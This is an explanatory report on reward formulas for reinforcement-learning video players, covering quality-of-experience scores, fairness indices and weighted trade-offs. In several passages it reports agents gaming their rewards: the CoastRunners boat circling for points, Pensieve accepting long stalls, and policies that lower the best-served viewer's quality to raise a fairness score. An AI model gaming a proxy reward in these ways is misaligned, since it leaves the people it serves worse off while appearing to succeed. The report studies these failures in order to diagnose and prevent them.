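# Quality-of-experience rewards in reinforcement learning: how a weighted trade-off can reward policies nobody wants

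## Rewards, proxies and the video-streaming example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most *reward*, a number it receives after each action. Engineers have used it to train programs that play games, move robot arms and choose the picture quality of streamed video. A game's score can serve as the reward, but a service for people has no built-in score, so its designers write a formula that estimates how pleasing or annoying the service is to use. In video streaming, this estimate is called a quality-of-experience (QoE) score. Where several people share one internet connection, designers may add a second score for fairness and use one coefficient to set the balance between the two. A program can score highly on such a formula and still give people a service they would not choose.

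### Streaming over a shared link

A streaming server stores a film as short *segments*, each a few seconds long, and keeps versions of every segment at several *bitrates*, or amounts of data per second of video. A higher bitrate usually looks better but takes longer to download. The player on the viewer's device requests the segments one by one, stores them in a *buffer* as they arrive, and plays them in order. Before each request, the player uses a rule called an *adaptive bitrate algorithm* to choose the bitrate.

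Suppose a player has 8 seconds of video in its buffer and a connection that delivers 2 megabits per second. A four-second segment at 1.5 megabits per second contains 6 megabits and arrives in 3 seconds. The viewer watches 3 seconds of video during the download and the player gains 4, so the buffer grows to 9 seconds. The same segment at 5 megabits per second contains 20 megabits and takes 10 seconds to arrive. As Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) explain in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, a player cannot start a segment until all of it has arrived. The buffer therefore empties after 8 seconds and the picture freezes for 2. Engineers call this pause a *stall*, or rebuffering. When playback resumes, the buffer holds only 4 seconds, so the next choice is riskier than the last. The harm from choosing a high bitrate may therefore not appear until several segments later.

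When a phone and two televisions stream video over the same link, capacity that one player uses is unavailable to the others. If their combined bitrate exceeds the link's capacity for long enough, at least one player's buffer empties. The players may have no information about each other. A player may then detect only that its own downloads have slowed, which could be because the connection is weak or because another player has just switched to a higher picture quality.

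### The player as a learning agent

Many adaptive bitrate algorithms follow rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as taking the highest bitrate that recent download speeds would support. Reinforcement learning instead produces the rule from experience. Sutton and Barto's *Introduction* (2018), the opening chapter of the field's standard textbook, sets out most of the vocabulary. The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, here the software that picks bitrates in one player. Its *environment* is everything it deals with but does not control, such as the link and the other players. An *action* is the choice of a bitrate for the next segment. Before acting, the agent receives information such as the buffer level and the speed of recent downloads, and its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on this information. After acting, the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number,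 and then makes its next choice.

Training does not try to raise each reward separately. It tries to raise the *return*, which in the simplest case is the sum of all rewards over an *episode*, such as one viewing session:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

where T is the last step. (Trainers often discount as well, which means that they multiply later rewards by a factor that shrinks with time.) The sum matters because a good policy may have to accept poor rewards early on. Mao and colleagues ran their system, Pensieve, with a QoE score that gave a high reward for high-definition bitrates and a low one for everything else. Its policy fetched the first segments at 300 kilobits per second, the lowest setting, until the buffer was large. Then it jumped to 1,850 and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. A conventional planner that looked five segments ahead never made the jump and settled for something in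 between.

Pensieve improved average QoE by 12 to 25 percent over the best earlier algorithm across the conditions that Mao and colleagues tested. In *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran a learned policy at Facebook for a week on more than 30 million video sessions, and it beat the company's hand-engineered algorithms. But Pensieve was trained on the same QoE score used to measure its improvement, so how much viewers benefited depends on how well the formula reflects their experience.

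### Why designers reward a formula

All this rests on an assumption that Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, which is that anything people mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), another chapter of the textbook, they warn that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished". If a designer rewards a chess program for taking pieces, the program may find a way to take pieces but lose the game.

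By that advice, the designer of a video player should reward the viewer's actual experience, but nobody can observe it at every step. Viewers will not grade each four-second segment, and in training there is often no viewer. Pensieve's simulator gets through 100 hours of video in ten minutes, which is 90,000 decisions at one per segment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which learning programs surprised their makers, notes that human feedback at every step would generally be too expensive and slow. It gives another reason to use a substitute, which is that an agent would sometimes reach the real goal so rarely that a reward for it alone would teach it nothing.

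The designer builds a reward formula from things the video player can record. *SafeSABR* (2026), on video over Starlink satellite links, uses a typical formula, which adds points for bitrate and subtracts weighted penalties for seconds of stalling and for jumps in bitrate. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that designers reward in place of what people want, which is the *target*. Here the target is a session that the viewer is content with.

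A sensible proxy agrees with its target most of the time. People dislike stalls, so it makes sense for a formula to penalise them, but the formula can still misrepresent what viewers want in ordinary ways. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh cite studies in which viewers differ widely in how they rank sharpness, smoothness and freedom from stalls, while a formula with fixed weights treats all viewers alike. *SafeSABR* warns that a policy can have a high expected QoE because most sessions go well, while the average hides a few very bad ones.

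Training makes the mismatch worse because it searches for high scores and will find cases where the score diverges from the goal. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the best-known example, an agent they trained to earn points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire, for a score about 20 percent above that of human players, without needing to finish the race. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same reward would probably have done no harm on a course without the lagoon, so a reward formula cannot be judged without the environment in which the agent will use it. This suggests that a streaming formula that is harmless on a fast connection might do harm on a crowded one.

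*Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers what the proxy was meant to represent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds a test under which a policy is hacking if it does worse on the true objective than an ordinary baseline policy. For example, automated cars are hacking when they raise average speed by blocking a highway's on-ramps and leave traffic worse off than human drivers do.

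### A bad objective or a missed policy

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) argues that the word "hacking" unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed formula. The formula is often at fault, but an agent can also behave badly because it has optimised a good formula poorly, and in that case changing the formula is the wrong fix.

A *specification failure* is a fault in the reward. The policy with the highest return is a bad one, so better training will only bring the agent closer to it. An *optimisation failure* can produce behaviour that looks exactly the same, but the fault is in the training, because the agent did not find an existing policy with a higher return.

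Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, demonstrates this on a grid of 25 squares. The agent starts in one corner and receives +10 for reaching the opposite corner, −10 for falling into one of two pits, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every ordinary step. When Jueng changes the reward for the pits to +5, the agent goes into them. It does so because it has explored too little to learn the best policy, which is still to walk to the far corner. That walk takes eight steps and returns 10 − 0.7 = 9.3, whereas the nearest pit is four steps away and returns 5 − 0.3 = 4.7. If the pits were worth +20, entering the nearest one would return 19.7 and would be the best policy, so more exploration would not stop the agent from doing it.

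Jueng can tell the cases apart because a computer can work out the best policy for 25 squares exactly. This isn't feasible for several players on a link whose speed varies, so researchers have to rely on partial tests. One is to look for another policy, even a crude hand-written rule, that earns a higher return under the same reward. If there is one, training has not found the best policy. The reward may still be at fault, though, because the best policy may also be a bad one.

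Another test checks the reward with simple arithmetic, without training anything. Knox and colleagues took nine published reward formulas for self-driving cars and compared two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which it never leaves its parking place. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine formulas gave the crash the higher score. Better training could not have fixed that. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, developed a related measure, which scores from −1 to 1 how closely a reward formula and a person agree in ranking sample runs. In a small study of eleven practitioners, it raised their rate of picking formulas that led to good policies by 41 percent. Researchers could easily apply the approach to video by showing people a sharp session that freezes and a blurrier one that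 does not, asking which they prefer, and checking whether the formula ranks them the same way.

Researchers do not always publish the information needed for such a diagnosis. Of the eight driving papers Knox and colleagues examined whose rewards included hints about how to drive, only three reported the return. Without the return, readers cannot tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from poor optimisation of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses much larger accidents, similarly recommends that investigators determine whether a failure came from the specification, the learning, the execution or some interaction of these before they blame the objective.

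### The weighted sum

With several viewers on one link, the obvious objective is to add up their QoE scores. *On the Efficiency and Fairness of Multiplayer HTTP-based Adaptive Video Streaming* (2016) explains why designers hesitate to stop there: each player usually serves a different person, and they all draw on the same link. A large total is little comfort to the one whose picture keeps freezing. Designers therefore bring in a fairness score, and Weil, Ringsdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Stream*, combine the two in the simplest possible way. They reward each player with

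αQoE + (1 − α)F

Here QoE is the score of that player's own viewer, F is a fairness index for all the viewers, and the coefficient α sets the balance between them. All three range from 0 to 1, and F reaches 1 when everyone has the same QoE. At α = 1 only the viewer's own quality counts, at α = 0 only fairness counts, and at α = 0.25 fairness has three times the weight of quality. An objective that multiplies each of several scores by a fixed number and adds the results is called a *weighted sum*.

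Suppose that α is 0.25 and that two viewers have steady QoE scores of 1.0 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.9. Weil and colleagues calculate F as 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the scores. The standard deviation here is 0.1, so F is 0.8, and the average reward of the two players is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.825

Now let the scores be 0.65 and 0.55. The mean drops to 0.6, but the scores lie closer together, so F rises to 0.9:

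0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.825

Both viewers have lost about a third of their quality or more, and the reward has not moved.

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no other policy is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. If the two outcomes above were the only options, both would be Pareto-optimal in QoE and F. The second would qualify because it has the higher F, even though neither viewer would pick it.

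Training an agent on this sum does not favor the outcome that both viewers prefer. Weil and colleagues trained agents on it and describe the trade-off that one of them learned as "effective in terms of return, but undesirable in practice". A high score on this sum therefore may not mean that viewers are satisfied.

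## How experience is turned into a quality score

The weighted sum αQoE + (1 − α)F takes each viewer's QoE as a known number, but researchers have to estimate it in several steps and lose some information at each one.

Most researchers define QoE in the words of Qualinet, a European research network, as "the degree of delight or annoyance of the user of an application or service". Qualinet ties this to the user's expectations, personality and current state. *Quality of Experience in Video Streaming* (2024) notes that the International Telecommunication Union has endorsed the definition, and stresses that it makes QoE subjective and personal. The same stream might please a train passenger watching on a phone and annoy someone who has just bought a large television.

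### From ratings to a curve

*A new QoE fairness index for QoE management* (Hoßfeld, Skorin-Kapov and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual way to score quality of experience. Researchers prepare a set of test conditions, such as web pages that take different times to load, and ask volunteers to rate each one, often on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for a condition is its *mean opinion score*. They then fit a curve that predicts this score from things a machine can measure. A service provider uses the curve to estimate scores for its live users, who don't rate anything.

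Averaging ratings hides disagreement. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deriving QoE in systems* that a mean opinion score of 3 can mean that everyone chose 3, or that half the volunteers chose 1 and the other half chose 5. In the second case, a provider who tunes the service for the average viewer is not tuning it for any real viewer. The mean also doesn't show how many people found the service good. People use rating scales differently too, so one person's 4 may express the same opinion as another person's 3. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Optimizing Adaptive Video Streaming with Human Feedback* that algorithms tuned to mean scores can behave unexpectedly for this reason, and they fit their own model to the relative order of ratings instead.

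Rating studies are expensive, so researchers test a few conditions and rely on the curve for the rest. Hoßfeld and colleagues give an example for video that plays at a fixed picture quality:

score = 1.5 + 3.5 × e^(−0.15t − 0.19n)

Here n is the number of stalls and t is their total length in seconds. A session without stalls scores 5.0. A single four-second stall lowers the score to 3.1, and four stalls of one second each lower it to 2.4. The viewers whose ratings produced this curve evidently disliked repeated interruptions as well as lost time.

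Because the curve bends, averaging the scores of individual sessions gives a different result from scoring an average session. Hoßfeld and colleagues simulated 100,000 video sessions with an average of about 2.5 stalls and 5 seconds of stalling. When they scored each session and then averaged the scores, they got 3.38. When they put the average number and length of stalls into the curve, they got 2.55. The second calculation assumes that every session had the average amount of stalling, although 29 percent had no stalls.

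A volunteer rates a whole session once, but a reinforcement learning agent should receive a reward after every segment. Designers usually score each segment and add up the scores, which assumes that the quality of a session is the sum of the quality of its segments. A two-second freeze during the opening titles then lowers the total by exactly as much as one during the last scene.

### The linear formula

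Mao and colleagues trained Pensieve on a formula from earlier work by Yin and colleagues (2015), and it has become the standard one:

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

Rₙ is the bitrate of segment n, and q converts it into a quality score. Tₙ is how long playback stalls while segment n downloads, and μ is the penalty for each second of stalling. The last term subtracts points whenever the quality changes between consecutive segments. In the simplest version, q(R) is the bitrate in megabits per second and μ is 4.3.

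Suppose that two people watch the same 40-second clip, which consists of ten segments. The first player stays at 2.85 megabits per second, which corresponds to 1080p video in Pensieve's tests, and never stalls. Its total is 10 × 2.85 = 28.5. The second player stays at 4.3 megabits per second, or 1440p, but freezes for 3.37 seconds. Its total is

10 × 4.3 − 4.3 × 3.37 = 43 − 14.5 = 28.5

The formula rates the two sessions as equal. On a phone, the first viewer would probably not notice the missing sharpness, while the second would almost certainly notice a freeze of more than three seconds. Hoßfeld's curve, which does not account for sharpness, gives the first session 5.0 and the second 3.2. If the second player had frozen ten times for a third of a second each, the curve would give it 1.8, but the linear total would still be 28.5 because the formula counts only the total freezing time.

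The score depends heavily on μ, which designers do not seem to set by asking viewers how much a freeze annoys them. *SABR* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the linear formula both to train its agent and to compare it with others. It sets μ to 4.3 for a video whose highest bitrate is 4.3 megabits per second, and to 40 for one whose highest bitrate is 40, so in both cases one second of freezing cancels one segment of the best quality. *SafeSABR* also sets μ to 40, but its bitrates go up to 120, so one segment of the best quality cancels three seconds of freezing.

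Mao and colleagues also tried two other versions of q. In the logarithmic version, extra bitrate adds less to the score when the bitrate is already high, and the other version strongly favours high definition. The table below shows how much freezing would cancel the gain from raising one segment from the second-highest bitrate to the highest under each formula, ignoring the penalty for switching.

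| Formula | Step in bitrate (megabits per second) | Penalty per second of freezing | Freezing that the step pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, logarithmic | 2.85 to 4.3 | 2.66 | 0.15 seconds |
| Mao and colleagues, linear | 2.85 to 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.34 seconds |
| Luo and colleagues, faster networks | 16 to 40 | 40 | 0.60 seconds |
| Mao and colleagues, high definition | 2.85 to 4.3 | 8 | 0.63 seconds |
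| *SafeSABR* | 60 to 120 | 40 | 1.50 seconds |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about ten. Part of the difference may be justified, since doubling the bitrate is a bigger step than raising it by half. But viewers presumably do not dislike a frozen picture ten times less because the video files are larger.

### The exponential formula

The linear formula has no lower limit, so one very long stall can push a session's total far below zero. Weil and colleagues needed a score between 0 and 1 that they could add to a fairness index. Following a recommendation of the International Telecommunication Union, they multiply the quality of a segment by a factor that shrinks exponentially with stall time. Apart from a similar factor for the delay before playback starts, their formula for one segment is

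QoE = [q + δ(1 − |q − q′|)] / (1 + δ) × e^(−λT)

Here q is the quality of the segment and q′ is the quality of the previous segment, both from 0 to 1. The coefficient δ sets how much a steady picture counts, T is the stall time in seconds, and λ sets how fast the score decays.

If λ were 0.5, a one-second stall would leave 61 percent of a segment's score, a four-second stall 14 percent and a ten-second stall less than 1 percent. This exponential formula is more realistic than a linear one in one respect, because a stall spoils a sharp picture more than a poor one. But a stall of any length can remove no more than the score of the segment it delays. In Pensieve's linear formula, a ten-second stall cancels ten segments of the best quality. In the exponential formula it cancels one, and a trained agent can exploit the fact that ten more seconds of stalling lower the score by almost nothing.

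### Measuring the picture

Both formulas need a value for picture quality. Bitrate is the easiest to obtain, but it doesn't measure how good the picture looks, since a still shot of a newsreader needs far less data than a football match to look equally good. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning in situ* that algorithms that aimed for a high bitrate did not get a correspondingly better picture. Of the five algorithms they compared, Pensieve had the second-highest bitrate but only the fourth-best picture.

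Researchers therefore often use metrics that compare the compressed picture with the original. Yan and colleagues used one called SSIM (structural similarity), which earlier research had found to correlate with viewers' opinions. Netflix developed another, VMAF, which combines several measurements into one score. Weil and colleagues based their quality values for phones and televisions on VMAF results for one animated film, *Big Buck Bunny*, so their environment assigns the same quality score to a given bitrate on a given device, whatever the video shows.

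Sharpening a video's frames or increasing their contrast before compression also tends to raise its VMAF score, even if viewers see no improvement or like the result less. Netflix later released a variant, VMAF NEG, that is meant to discount such gains. An agent that only picks bitrates cannot inflate scores this way, because it chooses among versions that someone else has encoded. But if some of those versions have inflated scores, it will learn to prefer them during training.

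### A trial with real viewers

Simulations cannot show whether a better score means a happier viewer. Yan and colleagues built Puffer, a free website that streams six American television channels live. In a randomised trial, the website assigned each session one of five bitrate algorithms without telling the viewer which. The main experiment ran for about eight months of 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, totalling 13.1 years of video.

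One of the algorithms was Pensieve, and another was a simple rule that chooses the bitrate based on how full the buffer is. Two were planners that predict the connection speed and look a few segments ahead, and one of these, RobustMPC, made deliberately cautious predictions. The fifth was the researchers' own system, Fugu, in which a neural network predicts how long each segment will take to arrive and a conventional planner then chooses the bitrate.

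Fugu and both planners maximised a linear QoE formula with SSIM as the quality term and a penalty of 100 points per second of stalling. The table shows roughly what each of the five algorithms would score per two-second segment on that formula, based on the trial's averages, alongside the time viewers chose to stay.

| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality (SSIM, decibels) | Change in quality (decibels) | Approximate score per segment | Average minutes on the site |
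|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 | 15.6 | 33.6 |
| MPC planner | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| Buffer rule | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 | 15.1 | 32.1 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
| RobustMPC planner | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 | 14.8 | 31.0 |

Fugu has both the best score and the longest average viewing time, 5 to 9 percent longer than the other algorithms. The MPC planner, however, has the second-best score but the shortest viewing time. This is weak evidence against the formula, because each average viewing time has a margin of error of 0.8 or 0.9 minutes and the four lower ones are too close together to rank. Fugu's lead in viewing time is also hard to interpret. It came entirely from the 4 percent of sessions that lasted more than three hours, and Yan and colleagues write that they do not fully understand it. Viewing time is also an imperfect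 measure of satisfaction, since people sometimes stop watching for reasons unrelated to the video.

Pensieve had beaten both planners and a buffer rule in its designers' tests, but on Puffer its picture quality was worse than the buffer rule's and it stalled only slightly less. Its reward may be part of the reason, because Pensieve was the only one of the five systems that used bitrate instead of SSIM. Its training may also have contributed, because the simulator it learned in left out much of what happens on real connections. Yan and colleagues trained a new version on connection speeds recorded from Puffer's viewers. It did better than the original but still significantly worse than the buffer rule. They could not adapt Pensieve to use SSIM, so the trial does not show how much of the shortfall came from the reward.

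### Good correlation and strong optimisation

The trial also supports the use of QoE formulas. Fugu plans by maximising a linear formula, and it gave viewers a sharper and steadier picture than any rival and stalled less than all but one. Several studies have calibrated such formulas against people's opinions or behaviour. Hoßfeld's team treats QoE as a reasonable proxy for how useful a service is to its users, but advises providers to check this for individual services where necessary.

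Training on real viewers instead would be extremely slow, because an agent has to detect the effects of small changes to its behaviour. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of streamed video to distinguish two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15 percent.

Researchers measure a score's correlation with viewers' experience on a particular set of sessions, and training changes which sessions occur. Suppose a score is the sum of the viewer's true experience and an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed. If the score has a correlation of 0.9 with true experience, the error accounts for 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the variation in scores. When a designer tries many policies and keeps the one with the highest score, about 19 percent of its lead over the average policy is error, on average. With a correlation of 0.7, the share is about half. The chosen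 policy is still likely to be better than average, but by less than its score suggests.

The outcome can be much worse if errors are concentrated in one kind of session. On Puffer, only 4 percent of streams had any stall. A formula with a badly wrong stall penalty would score the other 96 percent as accurately as a correct formula, so it could still correlate well with viewers' opinions overall. But if the penalty is too low, an agent trained on the formula can get a higher score by accepting more stalls, and it will then produce many more of the sessions that the formula scores incorrectly.

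The simulations in *SafeSABR*, which replay recorded Starlink connections, seem to be an example of this. The cautious RobustMPC planner had an average QoE of 4,568, and 3.8 percent of its sessions stalled for more than ten seconds in total during a video of just over three minutes. Pensieve scored higher, at 4,645, but 35.0 percent of its sessions stalled for that long. It froze for an average of 20.5 seconds per session, compared with 1.7 for the planner. At 40 points per second, the extra freezing lowered Pensieve's score by about 750 points, so its higher bitrates must have added about 830 points more than the planner's did, after penalties for switching.

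Some of Pensieve's stalling was probably due to poor training, because Comyco, which learns by imitating a planner, stalled less and scored 4,732. That was the highest score in the comparison, but 25.3 percent of Comyco's sessions still stalled for more than ten seconds. No viewers rated any of these sessions. A set of ordinary sessions like Puffer's would contain very few with stalls that long, so a designer would need ratings of the trained policy's own sessions to know whether the formula still holds after training.

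## What a fairness index measures and what it ignores

The fairness index F in αQoE + (1 − α)F depends only on how equal the viewers' QoE scores are, not on whether they are high or low. Its designers intended this, and it does little harm when people read F alongside an average. But when F is part of a reward, an agent may be able to increase its reward by making the best-served viewer worse off.

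### The index and its requirements

Hoßfeld, Skorin-Kapov and colleagues (2016), in *Definition of QoE Fairness in Shared Systems*, proposed F as a measure for any service that several people share:

F = 1 − 2σ / (H − L)

The fairness index is F = 1 − 2σ/(H − L), where σ is the standard deviation of the users' scores and H and L are the highest and lowest possible scores. σ is largest when half of the users have the highest possible score and the other half have the lowest. It then equals (H − L)/2, so F is 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula becomes 1 − 2σ, which is the form Weil and colleagues use.

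In their longer 2018 paper, Hoßfeld and colleagues list six requirements for such an index. Five come from earlier work on sharing network capacity. The index should work for any number of users, and it should not change when researchers convert the scores to another scale, such as from 1–5 to 0–100. It should stay between 0 and 1, change continuously with the scores, and be intuitive, with 1 meaning perfect equality and 0 meaning the most unequal case.

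The sixth requirement, QoE level independence, is new. If every user's score rises or falls by the same amount, the index must stay the same. For example, a service that everyone rates 4 out of 5 is better than one that everyone rates 3, but it is not fairer, because both treat all users alike.

A service that everyone rates 1, the worst possible score, therefore has an F of 1. Hoßfeld and colleagues show how this can happen with a web server whose users share its capacity equally. As the server approaches overload, pages load so slowly that everyone has the same terrible experience, and F approaches 1.

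Their video-stalling example shows the same pattern. Each viewer can have up to ten one-second stalls, and the exponential curve from the last section converts their number into a score from 1 to 5. With an average of 1.5 stalls per viewer, the average score is about 3.7 and F is about 0.61, because some viewers have no stalls and others have several. With an average of 6 stalls, the average score drops to about 2.0 and F rises to about 0.85. If all viewers have ten stalls, F is 1.

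Hoßfeld and colleagues also compare a service that 10 percent of users rate 5 and 90 percent rate 1 with one that half rate 3 and half rate 5. They mistakenly call the first fairer, though their formula gives it 0.40 and the second 0.50. The first would score higher if fewer than about 6.7 percent of users rated it 5 and the rest rated it 1. With 5 percent rating it 5, for example, F is 0.56, so the index ranks a service that almost everyone gives the worst possible score above one that nobody rates below 3.

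Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, describe definitions of fairness that include an efficiency requirement: if all users prefer one outcome to another, the index or objective must rank it higher. They point out that without this requirement, giving nothing to everyone can count the same as giving something to everyone. F cannot meet the requirement because it does not depend on the QoE level.

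### Jain's index and max-min fairness

Network engineers had a popular fairness measure long before F. Jain's index, which dates from 1984, is the square of the average divided by the average of the squares:

J = (mean of y)² / (mean of y²)

The meaning of J is clear when y is bandwidth. If 30 percent of users share a link equally and the others get nothing, J is 0.3. The table compares J with F for ratings from 1 to 5.

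| Users' ratings | Average | F | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% at 5, 95% at 1 | 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Half at 3, half at 5 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 90% at 5, 10% at 1 | 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 10% at 5, 90% at 1 | 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Half at 1, half at 5 | 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

Hoßfeld and colleagues reject Jain's index for QoE partly because its value depends on the rating scale. The index needs a scale with a true zero, as bandwidth has, but a rating of 1 out of 5 does not mean "no experience". Converting the ratings in the fifth row to a scale from 0 to 1 lowers the index from 0.58 to 0.10, although nobody's opinion has changed. The index also gives the most unequal case a higher value than the fifth row.

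Jain's index partly accounts for the QoE level, since a given gap between users lowers the index less when the average is high. This can change which outcome a weighted sum favours. With α at 0.25, the sum with F gave the same reward to viewers with scores of 1.0 and 0.8 as to viewers with 0.65 and 0.55. With Jain's index in place of F, the reward would be about 0.97 for the first pair and 0.89 for the second. Hoßfeld and colleagues consider F's stronger reaction to differences between users a strength, but in a reward it also strengthens the incentive to remove those differences by lowering the best scores. Jain's index weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, since it also reaches 1 when everyone has the same poor score.

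Some designers include a related measure, the standard deviation divided by the average, in each agent's reward. Reuel and Ma note that this penalises an agent for getting too much as well as too little.

Max-min fairness is a rule for dividing capacity so that nobody's bitrate can rise without lowering the bitrate of someone who has no more than they do. Suppose three people share a link of 6 megabits per second, and one of them, on an old phone, can use only 1. The max-min fair allocation gives the phone 1 and the other two 2.5 each. Giving everyone 1 would be perfectly equal, but the rule excludes it because two of the three could have more without taking anything from the third. Max-min fairness therefore does not reward lowering one person's bitrate when nobody else benefits. Its weakness is that it requires taking a lot from well-served users to raise the worst-served user's bitrate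 slightly, even if this uses the network inefficiently. Some welfare functions that reward gains to the worst-off build on the same idea.

### When levelling down pays

*Levelling down* means raising equality by making the better-off worse off while nobody gains. Whether it raises a weighted sum depends on α and on how far the best-served viewer is ahead of the others. The following calculation is original to this report.

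If n viewers have scores from 0 to 1 with mean m and standard deviation σ, the average of the rewards that Weil and colleagues give to the players is

U = αm + (1 − α)(1 − 2σ)

Suppose that the score of one viewer, y_k, falls by a small amount ε and the other scores stay the same. The mean falls by ε/n, so the quality part of U loses αε/n. If viewer k was above the mean, the scores also move closer together. The standard deviation shrinks by about ε(y_k − m)/(nσ), so the fairness part gains 2(1 − α) times that amount. The gain is larger than the loss when

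(y_k − m)/σ > α / (2(1 − α))

The left side is how many standard deviations viewer k is above the mean. In a group of n viewers, this can be at most √(n − 1), which happens when all the other viewers have the same lower score. The table shows the threshold for several values of α and the smallest group in which a viewer can exceed it.

| α | Standard deviations above the mean | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
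| 0.25 | 1/6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3/2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9/2 | 22 |

For any α below 1, a large enough group can include a viewer for whom a lower score would raise U. Raising α only makes such cases rarer. At α = 0.25 they are normal, because lowering the best-served viewer's score would raise U in any group of up to 36 viewers with unequal scores.

Take four viewers with scores of 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and let α be 0.75. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.346, which puts the first viewer 1.73 standard deviations above the mean. Then

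U = 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.693) = 0.377

If the first viewer's score falls to 0.9, the mean falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.303:

U = 0.75 × 0.375 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.606) = 0.380

The reward has risen slightly even though the first viewer's score has fallen and no other score has improved. It keeps rising as that score falls further, and reaches 0.40 when all four viewers are at 0.2.

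With two viewers, the better-served one is always one standard deviation above the mean, so levelling down raises U whenever α is below 2/3, however small the gap. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) proves a matching result for a reward that is a weighted sum of a decision-maker's profit, the welfare of two groups and the equality between them. If welfare has at least as much weight as equality, the best policy leaves at least one group no worse off than it would be under a policy that pursues only profit. If equality has more weight, both groups can lose. For two viewers, the welfare and equality weights in the paper's formula are equal at α = 2/3, where U ranks outcomes by the score of the worse-served viewer.

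This analysis treats the players as a team trying to raise the average reward. A player trying to raise only its own reward gains less by leveling down, because the whole loss of quality counts against that reward. Its threshold is n times as high. At α = 0.25, the better-served of two players would still gain by lowering its own viewer's quality, but at α = 0.5 or above, no player would, whatever the size of the group.

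### Whether anyone can use the freed bandwidth

The calculation assumes that nobody benefits when the best-served viewer loses quality, but the weighted sum is higher if the freed bandwidth goes to the other viewers. If the three worse-served viewers in the example share the 0.1 that the first one loses, U rises from 0.377 to 0.406, about ten times the gain from discarding it. An agent that lowers the best-served viewer's quality without sharing the bandwidth, when it could have, has therefore missed a better policy, which is an optimisation failure.

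Viewers can share capacity when they use the same overloaded link, a higher bitrate fits into the freed capacity, and the other players detect and use it. But the stored bitrates may be too far apart for this. Suppose two viewers share 5 megabits per second and the server offers versions at 1.85 and 2.85. They can't both have the higher one, because that would take 5.7. Either one gets 2.85 and the other gets 1.85, or both get 1.85 and 1.3 megabits per second go unused.

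If the two versions have quality scores of 0.8 and 0.7, then at α = 0.25 the unequal choice has a U of 0.86 and the equal choice has 0.93. Using the megabit that the equal choice frees could only swap which viewer gets the better version. Even a perfect optimiser choosing between these options would therefore leave that megabit unused, so the fault here is in the reward.

The viewers could take turns with the sharper picture, which would give both a better session than staying at 1.85. Whether the reward favours this depends on when the designer calculates F. Taking turns counts as fair if F compares scores for whole sessions, but every turn counts as unequal if F compares scores for each segment.

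When one player loses quality, the others don't always gain capacity they can use. A player that requests its next segment too late leaves the link idle and may stall. If players stall together for equally long, their fairness index F can still be 1. A phone already showing the sharpest picture its screen can display gains nothing from more bandwidth.

Meta's advertising system shows that a large company can also miss an outcome that is better for everyone. In 2022 Meta agreed with the US Department of Justice to make the audience for each housing advertisement resemble, in gender and estimated race, the audience the advertiser had targeted. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the program Meta built for this, which uses reinforcement learning to adjust bids in advertising auctions. The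 program earns reward when a group that has seen too little of an advertisement sees it more, and loses reward when a group that has seen too much of it sees it more. The reward contains no term for how many different people see the advertisement.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with the system active for one advertisement in each pair. The system made the audiences more balanced, but it also lowered the number of people reached by 9.82 percent on average and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02 percent. For a hair product that Meta would otherwise have shown mostly to Black women, both groups being compared lost exposure in four of six pairs.

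When Imana and colleagues split the same budget evenly among four demographic groups, the advertisements usually reached more people in every group than with Meta's system. The experiment cannot show whether Meta's system reached fewer people because of its reward, the auction or something else. The two advertisements in each pair were also shown to separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have differed.

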